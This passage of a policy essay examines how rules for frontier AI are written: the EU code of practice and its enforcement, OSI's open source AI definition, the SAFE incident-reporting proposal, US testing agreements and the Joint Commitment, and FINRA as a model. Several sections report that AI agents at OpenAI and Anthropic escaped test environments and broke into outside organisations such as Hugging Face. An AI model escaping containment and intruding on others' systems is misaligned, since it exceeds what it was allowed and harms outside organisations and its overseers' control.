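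The sharpest dispute over the drafts concerned which risks developers must examine. The first two drafts put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The third, in March 2025, moved it to an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code requires developers to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks themselves, including risks to fundamental rights.

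Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts. Outside testing was one of the contested subjects, but it stayed in with exceptions. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have independent evaluators test an advanced model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a large loophole, because few organisations can do this testing.

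The code does not forbid developers to publish model weights, and they need not guard a model against theft if people can already download a more capable one. Before releasing an advanced model in any form, a developer must judge that its risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself and has sent to the AI Office. Each company must therefore set and justify its own thresholds, but the code does not set a common one, so OpenAI's "Critical" rating could remain specific to OpenAI.

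Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access. Providers attended special workshops with the experts, while civil society groups mostly had large online meetings where they could say little. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It explained that providers were the main companies the code addressed, and it promised to share the minutes with everyone else. The experts had good reason to consult developers, but it is harder to see why the developers' critics could not attend.

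When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told companies that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, but her wording supports the campaigners' complaint.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed. Mistral publishes weights, but Meta and the Chinese developers were then among the most important companies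 doing so. The code therefore had the least support among developers that publish weights, which nobody can recall after release.

Signing a code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, lawmakers wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. If the Commission considers a code adequate, a signatory can still rely on it to show compliance. Signatories also know in advance what the AI Office will look for. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them. The regulation took away the Commission's power to approve a code by formal legal act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

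### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

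Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter a large developer. For one with sales of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. As in the earlier example, deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the Commission caught one breach in four, a €1.2 billion fine would deter only a firm that stood to gain less than €300 million. A developer may expect to earn more than that from a few months' lead over its rivals, so the power to take a model off the market could matter more than the fine.

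The European Commission has moved cautiously so far. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first known use of those powers in September, when the Commission asked some developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. It did not name them.

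In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about more serious events. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies had escaped their test environments and broken into outside organisations, including Hugging Face. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the replies.

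Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, since the break-ins happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Stanciuc's account includes the counterargument that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk properly, and that the exemption might not remove the duty to do so. If the exemption covers the incidents, a developer could escape the rules for some of its most dangerous mistakes because it made them before release. A release norm that applied only from release would have the same gap.

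The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' statements, because the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The office has some help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

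### Courts, and choices nobody voted on

The main argument for giving private rules legal backing is that it adds a penalty for breaking them, which Do Not Track lacked. It also gives people access to a court, and the Court of Justice of the EU has twice considered how far that protection extends.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock used under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court ruled that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The standard had that status because the Commission had requested it, supervised it and published a reference to it, and because following it had legal effects.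 But the Irish courts still had to decide whether the supplier had broken its contract, since the standard did not settle that question.

The ruling also made the Commission answerable for the standards it cites, because the Court expected it to monitor the drafting closely and check the final text. The Commission says it has since revised its requests and its guidance to officials.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four standards that standards bodies sell, covering toys and the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed this objection, because the standards formed part of EU law.

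The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It concluded that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay closed, and said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Commission's position follows the Court's reasoning, which rests on a text's legal effects. But people can then read a rule once it binds companies and still not learn who argued for a weaker version. The public enquiry only partly fixes this, since it shows outsiders a finished draft.

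The rulings also do not make it easy to challenge a standard for being too weak. EU law limits when a private person can ask the Court to annul a general measure, so most people would need a concrete dispute like the builder's. Outsiders have even fewer ways to challenge the code of practice. The Commission does not cite it in the Official Journal as a standard, and Parliament can object to a standard but has no procedure for objecting to the code. The reasoning in *James Elliott* may not extend to a text with such limited legal effect.

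The argument against legal backing is that it turns committee members into lawmakers. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of a standard on bias in AI systems, whose drafters must decide how much bias may remain. That is an ethical question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. They also note that policymakers may like to hand sensitive questions to technical bodies because the public pays less attention there.

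Defenders can reply that elected politicians wrote the requirements, that the Commission checks each standard against them, and that Parliament can object. This is a good answer when the law is specific. If legislators require a developer to find out whether a model helps novices make weapons, experts can design the test without making a political decision. But if legislators require only that risks be "acceptable", the experts who define that word make the political decision, and officials have nothing definite to check their work against. The code of practice keeps that power from its thirteen authors, mostly by leaving it with the developers.

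### Ball's licensed private bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different way to give private rules legal force in the United States. The government would license several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that joined one and were certified would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have harmed) when users misuse their models. Joining would be voluntary, whereas American brokers must join their self-regulator, FINRA.

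If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could today sue the developer for negligence, though it might lose. Under Ball's proposal, it could not sue the developer, but it could sue the criminal if they were found.

Developers' incentive to join depends on how much they expect such lawsuits to cost them. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year, and certification would cost it $80 million in testing and slower releases, it will stay out. If it expects claims of $200 million, it will join, but the protection will then deprive victims of a good deal of money. The public benefits only if certification leads developers to prevent enough additional harm to make up for that loss.

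Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different methods and compete on cost and quality, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on a government agency that can tell a lenient body from an efficient one. That agency would need much the same expertise as the EU's AI Office.

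The proposal does have two advantages over the European approach. Ball would have companies certified rather than individual models, because developers now update models almost weekly. The rules would cover a company's research and internal use as well as its releases, so they would clearly apply to an escape during testing. A private body could also pass on safety information that competition law discourages developers from sharing directly with each other.

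Open-weight models fit the scheme badly. Their developers may have the most to gain from protection against misuse claims, but can do the least to prevent misuse after release. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change. He saw the decision as partly technical and partly political, and would assign it to the new system. Private bodies might then make the same kind of choice that troubles critics of European standards. Foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts also have little reason to want the protection.

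## The attempt to define an open AI model

Ball would let private bodies decide how to treat open-weight models. Those bodies, or a legislature that wanted to give open models lighter duties, would first need a definition of which models count as open. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, tried to write one between 2022 and 2024 through a public, multistakeholder process. No other public process has come as close to setting a norm for how developers share models.

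OSI started with an advantage that a new AI body would lack. Since 1998 it has maintained the Open Source Definition, which sets ten conditions for software licences, and a list of licences that meet them. OSI does not own the phrase "open source" and cannot fine anyone for misusing it, but companies and governments widely rely on its list. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) credits OSI with long setting the industry standard for software.

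### Why the software definition did not fit

One of the ten conditions is that authors share a program's source code, which OSI describes as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This is easy to apply to ordinary software, because a programmer edits the source code and converts it into a program that runs.

An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. Developers produce its weights by running training code over a large body of data. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and retrain it on new examples, which is how most people adapt models. But they can't see the training data, remove a bad source and train the model again from scratch, or check whether the data included the questions in a test. People disagreed about which kinds of modification an "open" model has to allow.

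### Who took part

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) first thought of imitating the long public consultation behind version 3 of the GPL, a widely used free software licence, and finishing in 2025. According to OSI's report on the process, every organisation it approached thought this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning, and that EU regulators would write their own definition. OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that developers, users and people affected by AI support the definition, and that some existing AI systems meet it.

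The board listed six groups of stakeholders: people who make AI systems, write licences, make regulations, adapt systems, use them, or are affected by them without choosing to use them. It called the last group "subjects" and gave the example of someone refused a loan. Standards bodies seldom name such people as participants. OSI hired the consultancy Do Big Good to run the process, and a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for recruiting people whom technical bodies often miss, including women in machine learning in Ghana and Botswana.

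More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part. OSI estimated that 31% developed open source AI and 46% deployed it. It also counted 90% as end users and nearly everyone as a subject, because their data had probably helped to train a model. By that definition, even an AI engineer is a subject, so the figure for subjects is weak evidence that people like the refused loan applicant were represented.

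The volunteers began in late 2023 with workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa. They adapted the four freedoms of the free software movement, so that anyone may use an open system for any purpose without permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it. OSI did not publish the names of the people at these workshops but corrected this in later stages. After complaints that in-person meetings excluded people, it moved most of the work online.

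### The vote on components

In February 2024, four working groups with 32 members in total each examined one system: Meta's Llama 2, the multilingual model BLOOM, the research model Pythia, and OpenCV, a software library for computer vision. Two of the eight people in the Llama group worked for Meta, and three of the six in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, the non-profit organisation that made it. Members went through a list of components, such as training code and datasets, and voted on whether people needed each one to use, study, modify and share the system. They initialled their votes on a public spreadsheet.

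OSI then compared each component's total with the average for all components. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives the thresholds.

| Votes, relative to the average component | Label | Components |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times | Required | Training, validation and testing code; code for running the model; architecture; weights and other parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
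| 1.5 to 2 times | Likely required | Code for preparing the data |
| 1 to 1.5 times | Maybe required | Training datasets, testing datasets, usage documentation, research paper |
| Less than the average | Likely not required, or not required | Model card, evaluation code, other datasets and data documentation |

This method ranks components but does not show whether members thought any of them were necessary. If every member had voted for every component, each would have scored the average, and none would have counted as required. Conversely, if 30 people had voted and the average component had received six votes, a component with 13 votes would have counted as required even though most people had not voted for it.

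OSI called the vote a signal of priorities, to be debated in public afterwards. OSI admits in its report that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to test whether it could leave training data off the list without letting in models like Llama. It also wanted to keep Pythia in, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States. Version 0.0.6 of the definition, published on 10 March, used that line.

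Volunteers then tried to check 13 systems against the drafts, but most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Among the systems for which OSI reached a result, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral lacked required components. The definition's requirements therefore separated the models as OSI had hoped, but OSI had chosen those requirements with these models in mind. The difficulty of the exercise also persuaded OSI to keep certifying only licences, not AI systems, so no official body checks a developer's claim to meet the definition.

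### What version 1.0 requires

OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To call a system open source AI, a developer must provide three things:

- The weights and other parameters, on terms that allow the four freedoms.
- The complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under a licence OSI approves.
- "Data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

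The data information must describe all the data, including its origin and how the developer selected and labelled it. The developer must list data that is publicly available or on sale and say where to get it, but need only describe data that it cannot lawfully share. For example, a group of hospitals that trains a diagnostic model on patient records can keep the records private and still call the system open source if it publishes the weights, the code and a full description of the records.

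These conditions also cover parts of a system. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires "open source weights" to come with the data information and code used to produce them. A developer who publishes weights alone can call them open weights, but not open source.

### The dispute over training data

Critics objected that a model could qualify as open source even if its developer withheld the training data. FOSS Force (2025) lists this among the main complaints, along with the fear that the new definition would weaken the meaning of "open source" for software as well. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, were still unpersuaded a year after the definition's release.

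OSI's defenders replied that a stricter rule would often be illegal to follow. All Things Open, which runs open source conferences, published an argument that European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. Requiring full disclosure would also exclude any system built on private medical data and confine open source AI to smaller datasets. OSI added that few systems would meet such a rule, and that other groups were free to set stricter rules than its own. The Digital Public Goods Standard, for instance, already adds conditions to OSI's software definition.

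The legal argument is a good reason not to demand that developers publish patient records, but a weaker reason to call a model trained on them open source. If a company cannot publish a program's source code because someone else owns part of it, the program is still not open source, even though the company is not to blame. OSI was in effect choosing between keeping the old meaning, which would cover very few AI systems, and loosening it to cover more.

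The phrase "substantially equivalent" is also hard to test. Outsiders could test whether a description of the data is good enough by using it to train another model, which would be affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one. If they had the data itself, they could check many things without training a model.

In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Open Future saw value in a clear position on which systems are not open source. It left the data question unresolved and wanted an effort that went beyond the perspective of open source AI developers.

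### Objections to the process

OSI's report says some people considered the process undemocratic, thought OSI had selected volunteers unfairly, and saw no consensus in the results. Others noticed in September 2024 that only the Llama group had been able to cast votes of minus one. OSI recounted without those votes and got the same result. The recount corrected the error but did not address the objection that voting was the wrong method. OSI later wrote that a few people had mistaken the vote for democratic representation.

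Some companies, by contrast, complained that the process moved too fast for management to agree on an official position, even though their employees had volunteered. OSI conceded that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus. It accepted comments only in public, which left a record of who wanted what but discouraged some of the people it wanted to hear from.

OSI's funding also raised suspicion. The Sloan grant paid for outreach, but OSI depends on corporate sponsors too, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Meta called OSI a partner while rejecting its definition. Large developers benefit from a rule that lets them keep their data private. But the definition excluded Meta's and Microsoft's models, so it is hard to believe that sponsors controlled the text.

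The report records the objections "with no added commentary, explanation or judgment". Elsewhere, OSI answered the argument about data at some length. It responded to objections about the method and the choice of volunteers mostly by promising to do better next time. Resnick's version of rough consensus would have required a reasoned answer to the objections before publication, but OSI had fixed the publication date in advance.

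### The 2025 board election

Opponents then tried to change OSI from inside. In early 2025, Bradley Kuhn ran for the board with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and former OSI director, on a shared platform that included repealing the AI definition. Kuhn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. The charity had published his criticism that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source", though he campaigned from a personal website.

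OSI did not count the votes for three candidates. *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explains that two had not signed the current board agreement and a third had returned it late. In Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, said that the agreement was five years old and that nobody had previously run while publicly refusing to sign it. Kuhn replied that he and Fontana had signed copies with some text struck out. They objected to a clause that they read as requiring directors to support board decisions in public. Kuhn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) adds that OSI demanded signatures within 47 hours, before announcing any results, although Hinds had told candidates they need not sign unless they won.

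An organisation can reasonably ask its directors to accept common rules, but OSI could have published the full count and then declined to seat the winners. Because it did not publish the count, nobody knows whether the voters wanted the definition repealed. The vote was small in any case, with 47 valid ballots from affiliated organisations and 148 from individuals.

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, is one of those affiliates. Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, also ran for the board as an opponent of the definition, and OSI rejected the nomination. OSI had misstated how many seats of each type were open. In *OSI’s board of directors in 2025*, a thread on OSI's forum, a participant quoted the complaint that Debian would have nominated Faraone earlier, for an affiliate seat, had it not been for this error. In Debian's own debate about AI models that spring,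 Mo Zhou, who had sat in OSI's Llama group, proposed that a model released without its original training data should not count as free software under Debian's guidelines. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 to give members more time, so Debian did not adopt the stricter rule then.

OSI cancelled its 2026 board election. Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) describes past elections as "performatively democratic", open to manipulation and representative of only a small group. The votes were always advisory, because the existing board appoints directors. OSI asked a working group to recommend a better method by September 2026. Until OSI adopts one, critics of its definition will lack the advisory vote, which was the closest they had to a way of holding the board to account.

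### Who uses the definition

Mozilla, the Linux company SUSE, Bloomberg and the French government's digital directorate endorsed version 1.0. The developers that most clearly meet it are mainly research organisations. Meta rejected it, arguing that no single definition of open source AI exists and that its own licence restrictions help keep people safe. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. Their developers generally keep their training code and data private. They reach many users without OSI's label, so they have little reason to disclose more to earn it.

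As OSI's partners had feared, the AI Act became law with its own test of openness before version 1.0 of OSI's definition appeared. The Act exempts a provider from some documentation duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The provider does not have to publish the training code or the data information OSI requires, though it must still summarise the training content. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting OSI's definition. The exemption does not apply to the most advanced models, so it does not relieve their providers of the Act's safety duties.

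OSI had planned to consider suggested changes every quarter. At a conference in October 2025, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) was due to describe recommendations to the board for an updated version. In November 2026, Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported the first of a series of gatherings about the definition's future. Version 1.0 was still current at the start of December.

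### Grading openness instead

The component list that OSI's volunteers voted on came from the Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation developed in 2024. Matt White, Ibrahim Haddad, Cailean Osborne and others wrote it. Osborne also sat in OSI's Pythia group, so the two projects overlapped in people as well as content. The framework sorts models into three classes, and each class includes everything in the one below it:

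- Class III, Open Model: the architecture and final weights, with a technical report, evaluation results, and cards describing the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling: also the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, Open Science: also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and a research paper.

Developers must release each component under a suitable open licence, and they report their own models' status through an online tool. Grading avoids the argument that split OSI's supporters, because a model released without its training data gets a lower class. It also gives developers credit for each step towards openness, whereas under OSI's test they get none until they meet every requirement.

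OSI's volunteers rated the model card as probably unnecessary, but the framework requires one even for Class III, its lowest class, so a developer could meet OSI's definition and still not qualify for that class. A legislator who wants to exempt "open" models would also have to choose a class, which would restart the argument about data.

### What SAFE asks of open-model publishers

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop shared security tools, partly in answer to claims that open models are less safe. It soon had more than 120 members. The Stack lists Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral among them, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the change in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* because a single company had largely directed the alliance. Nvidia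 has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips that people use to run them.

The alliance's first proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation opened the text for public comment on 4 August. SAFE is a scheme for reporting incidents after they happen. Members would report cases in which an AI system enters somebody else's computers without authorisation or exposes confidential information, as well as some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed timetable:

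1. Notify the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. Report on repairs within 90 days.

The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. These provisions fit the summer's escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company belongs to the alliance. Members would get no legal protection for what they disclose, and government agencies could take part only as observers, with no control.

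SAFE's rules would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). In practice, they would require less of a company that publishes weights than of one that runs its own model. An Nvidia executive compared the software around an agent, which records what the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. When someone else downloads and runs a model, that person controls the records. The publisher may never learn of an incident, and the person running the model has no reason to join SAFE, especially if they meant to cause the incident. The proposal also sets no test or condition that a developer must meet before publishing weights.

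### Defining "open" and limiting release

OSI could publish its definition despite Meta's refusal to accept it because the refusal did little damage. Meta went on distributing Llama, and people who cared could look up why OSI did not consider it open source. If OSI had been setting a limit on release, one refusal by a developer as large as Meta would have made the model available to everyone. A mistake in a definition is also easy to correct, since OSI can issue version 1.1, whereas a committee that set a limit too loosely could not recall weights that had already been released.

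OSI's definition also rules out limits on who can use a model and for what. Its first freedom is to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A model therefore fails the definition if its licence bans using it to build weapons or if only vetted laboratories can download it, while a dangerous model published with all its code and data passes. This was intentional, since OSI set out to protect users' freedoms. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (September 2026) backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. Neither OSI's supporters nor the people who want some models to stay closed would have reason to trust it to decide which ones.

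A definition can still change what developers do if a law attaches a benefit to it. Suppose the EU gave its lighter duties only to models that met OSI's conditions. Developers who now publish only weights would have a reason to describe their training data, which would help outside researchers look for dangerous material in it. They would also have a reason to join OSI's next round and argue for looser conditions. OSI would then need sounder ways of counting opinions and answering objections than it had in 2024, when the main thing at stake was the use of the name "open source AI".

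## Who now writes the rules for releasing frontier models

A few officials and a few companies made the American arrangements of 2026, mostly in private. These arrangements concern whether a frontier model reaches the market at all, whereas the definition that OSI drafted in public concerned only the use of a name.

### Testing agreements with the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of NIST, the same agency that chose ML-KEM. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. By May 2026 five laboratories had testing agreements with CAISI.

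Only the developer and the agency take part in a test. Government specialists try to draw dangerous abilities out of a model and tell the developer what they find. In late 2024 the institute published reports on its tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, so at least some findings can be made public. But the agreements are voluntary, and a developer could withdraw, or release a model despite CAISI's doubts, without breaking any law.

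The government has other ways to stop a release. This summer, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 after its release, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations. No standards body could impose a penalty like the Fable 5 shutdown. But Anthropic could not have learned beforehand from any published release norm what would trigger the shutdown, or what it had to do to get its model back.

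### The June order and the August framework

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony at short notice. An anonymous blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), attributes the cancellation to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who reportedly warned Trump about voluntary reviews. Trump signed an order in June that, by the blog's account, provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's public release. He also told the National Security Agency to write classified benchmarks for frontier models' hacking abilities, and gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

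In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for reviews before release but did not publish it. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a test of hacking skill can teach hacking. It is harder to see why the framework itself should be secret. Customers can't find out what a review involved, and security researchers who think the reviewers are looking for the wrong things have no text to criticise.

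A developer that skips a voluntary review breaks no rule, but after what happened to Fable 5, it might reasonably fear export controls. The review may therefore be less voluntary in practice than on paper, though outsiders cannot judge by how much.

### The Joint Commitment

The best-known arrangement began in late September at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports from Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg left with the idea, drafted a text and sent it to other executives. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the wording.

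Trump hosted the executives for lunch on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, but their companies did not sign. The public could read the text only after the signing, when Trump posted it on his social network that evening.

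Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other people's systems.
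2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

Listed companies have their accounts audited in much this way, but against rules that somebody else wrote. The signatories did not agree on a common level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, so an auditor would check whether each company's own controls work. A company with lax limits could pass by applying them faithfully. The Joint Commitment covers who checks and who is told about the checks, but not when a model may be released or to whom.

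The agreement has no penalty for a breach. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". He argued that a company puts itself at stake if something goes wrong. This has some basis. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that OpenAI already faced a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and rivals can police one another only if they can see one another's breaches, just as retaliation required in the earlier example of two firms.

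Outside opinion on the commitment varied. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered.

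### The December deadlines

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows up on the promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

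On 3 December task force officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and agreed dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
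- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The dates are an improvement because a missed one will be visible, but they cover only hiring and meetings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, the minimum standards are internal to each company, and the pledges are still voluntary. Each company will also choose its own auditor, and regular outside audits did not prevent the breach at DigiNotar.

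Britain produced its own pledge in the same week. About two months after King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, released the ten Dumfries House Principles, which it had drafted. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories, who promise a "human-centred approach" to AI. As with the promises companies made in Seoul, a signatory that breaks this one risks little beyond its reputation.

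### How FINRA works

Several of the people involved want a firmer arrangement, and they repeatedly cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as an example to follow. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It is a supervised self-regulator, meaning that the industry runs and pays for it while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can approve, change or veto its rules.

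With few exceptions, a firm that wants to sell securities to the public has to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels has to stop. In effect, Congress gave a private body control over access to this market. The threat of losing its whole business would deter the firm in the earlier example even if FINRA caught only one breach in four.

Members' fees fund FINRA, so it does not depend on Congress for its budget and can pay more than the civil service. Thomas thinks this matters a great deal for AI, where he estimates that a very good engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

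Its board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor must have no material business relationship with an industry member. Even if the ten industry governors vote together, they need two more votes to pass a rule. The word "public" is a little misleading, since no voter elects these governors. They are independent of the industry, but that doesn't mean they represent the investors it might cheat.

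A new rule goes through the following steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft it and the board approves it.
2. FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments from anyone.
3. The SEC approves or rejects it. It can also rewrite existing rules on its own initiative, under a power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them.
4. Once the SEC approves the rule, it binds every member with the force of law.

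FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break a rule. A firm that disagrees can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. At the IETF, by contrast, appeals stay within the organisation and its parent society.

None of this guarantees that the supervision works. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, which he ran through a part of the firm that they did not supervise. The SEC did supervise that part and had received detailed warnings, but it also missed the fraud.

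### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay proposing an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. Industry would pay for it and the federal government would supervise it. He told Axios he wanted it operating before the end of the year. Review of models before release would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

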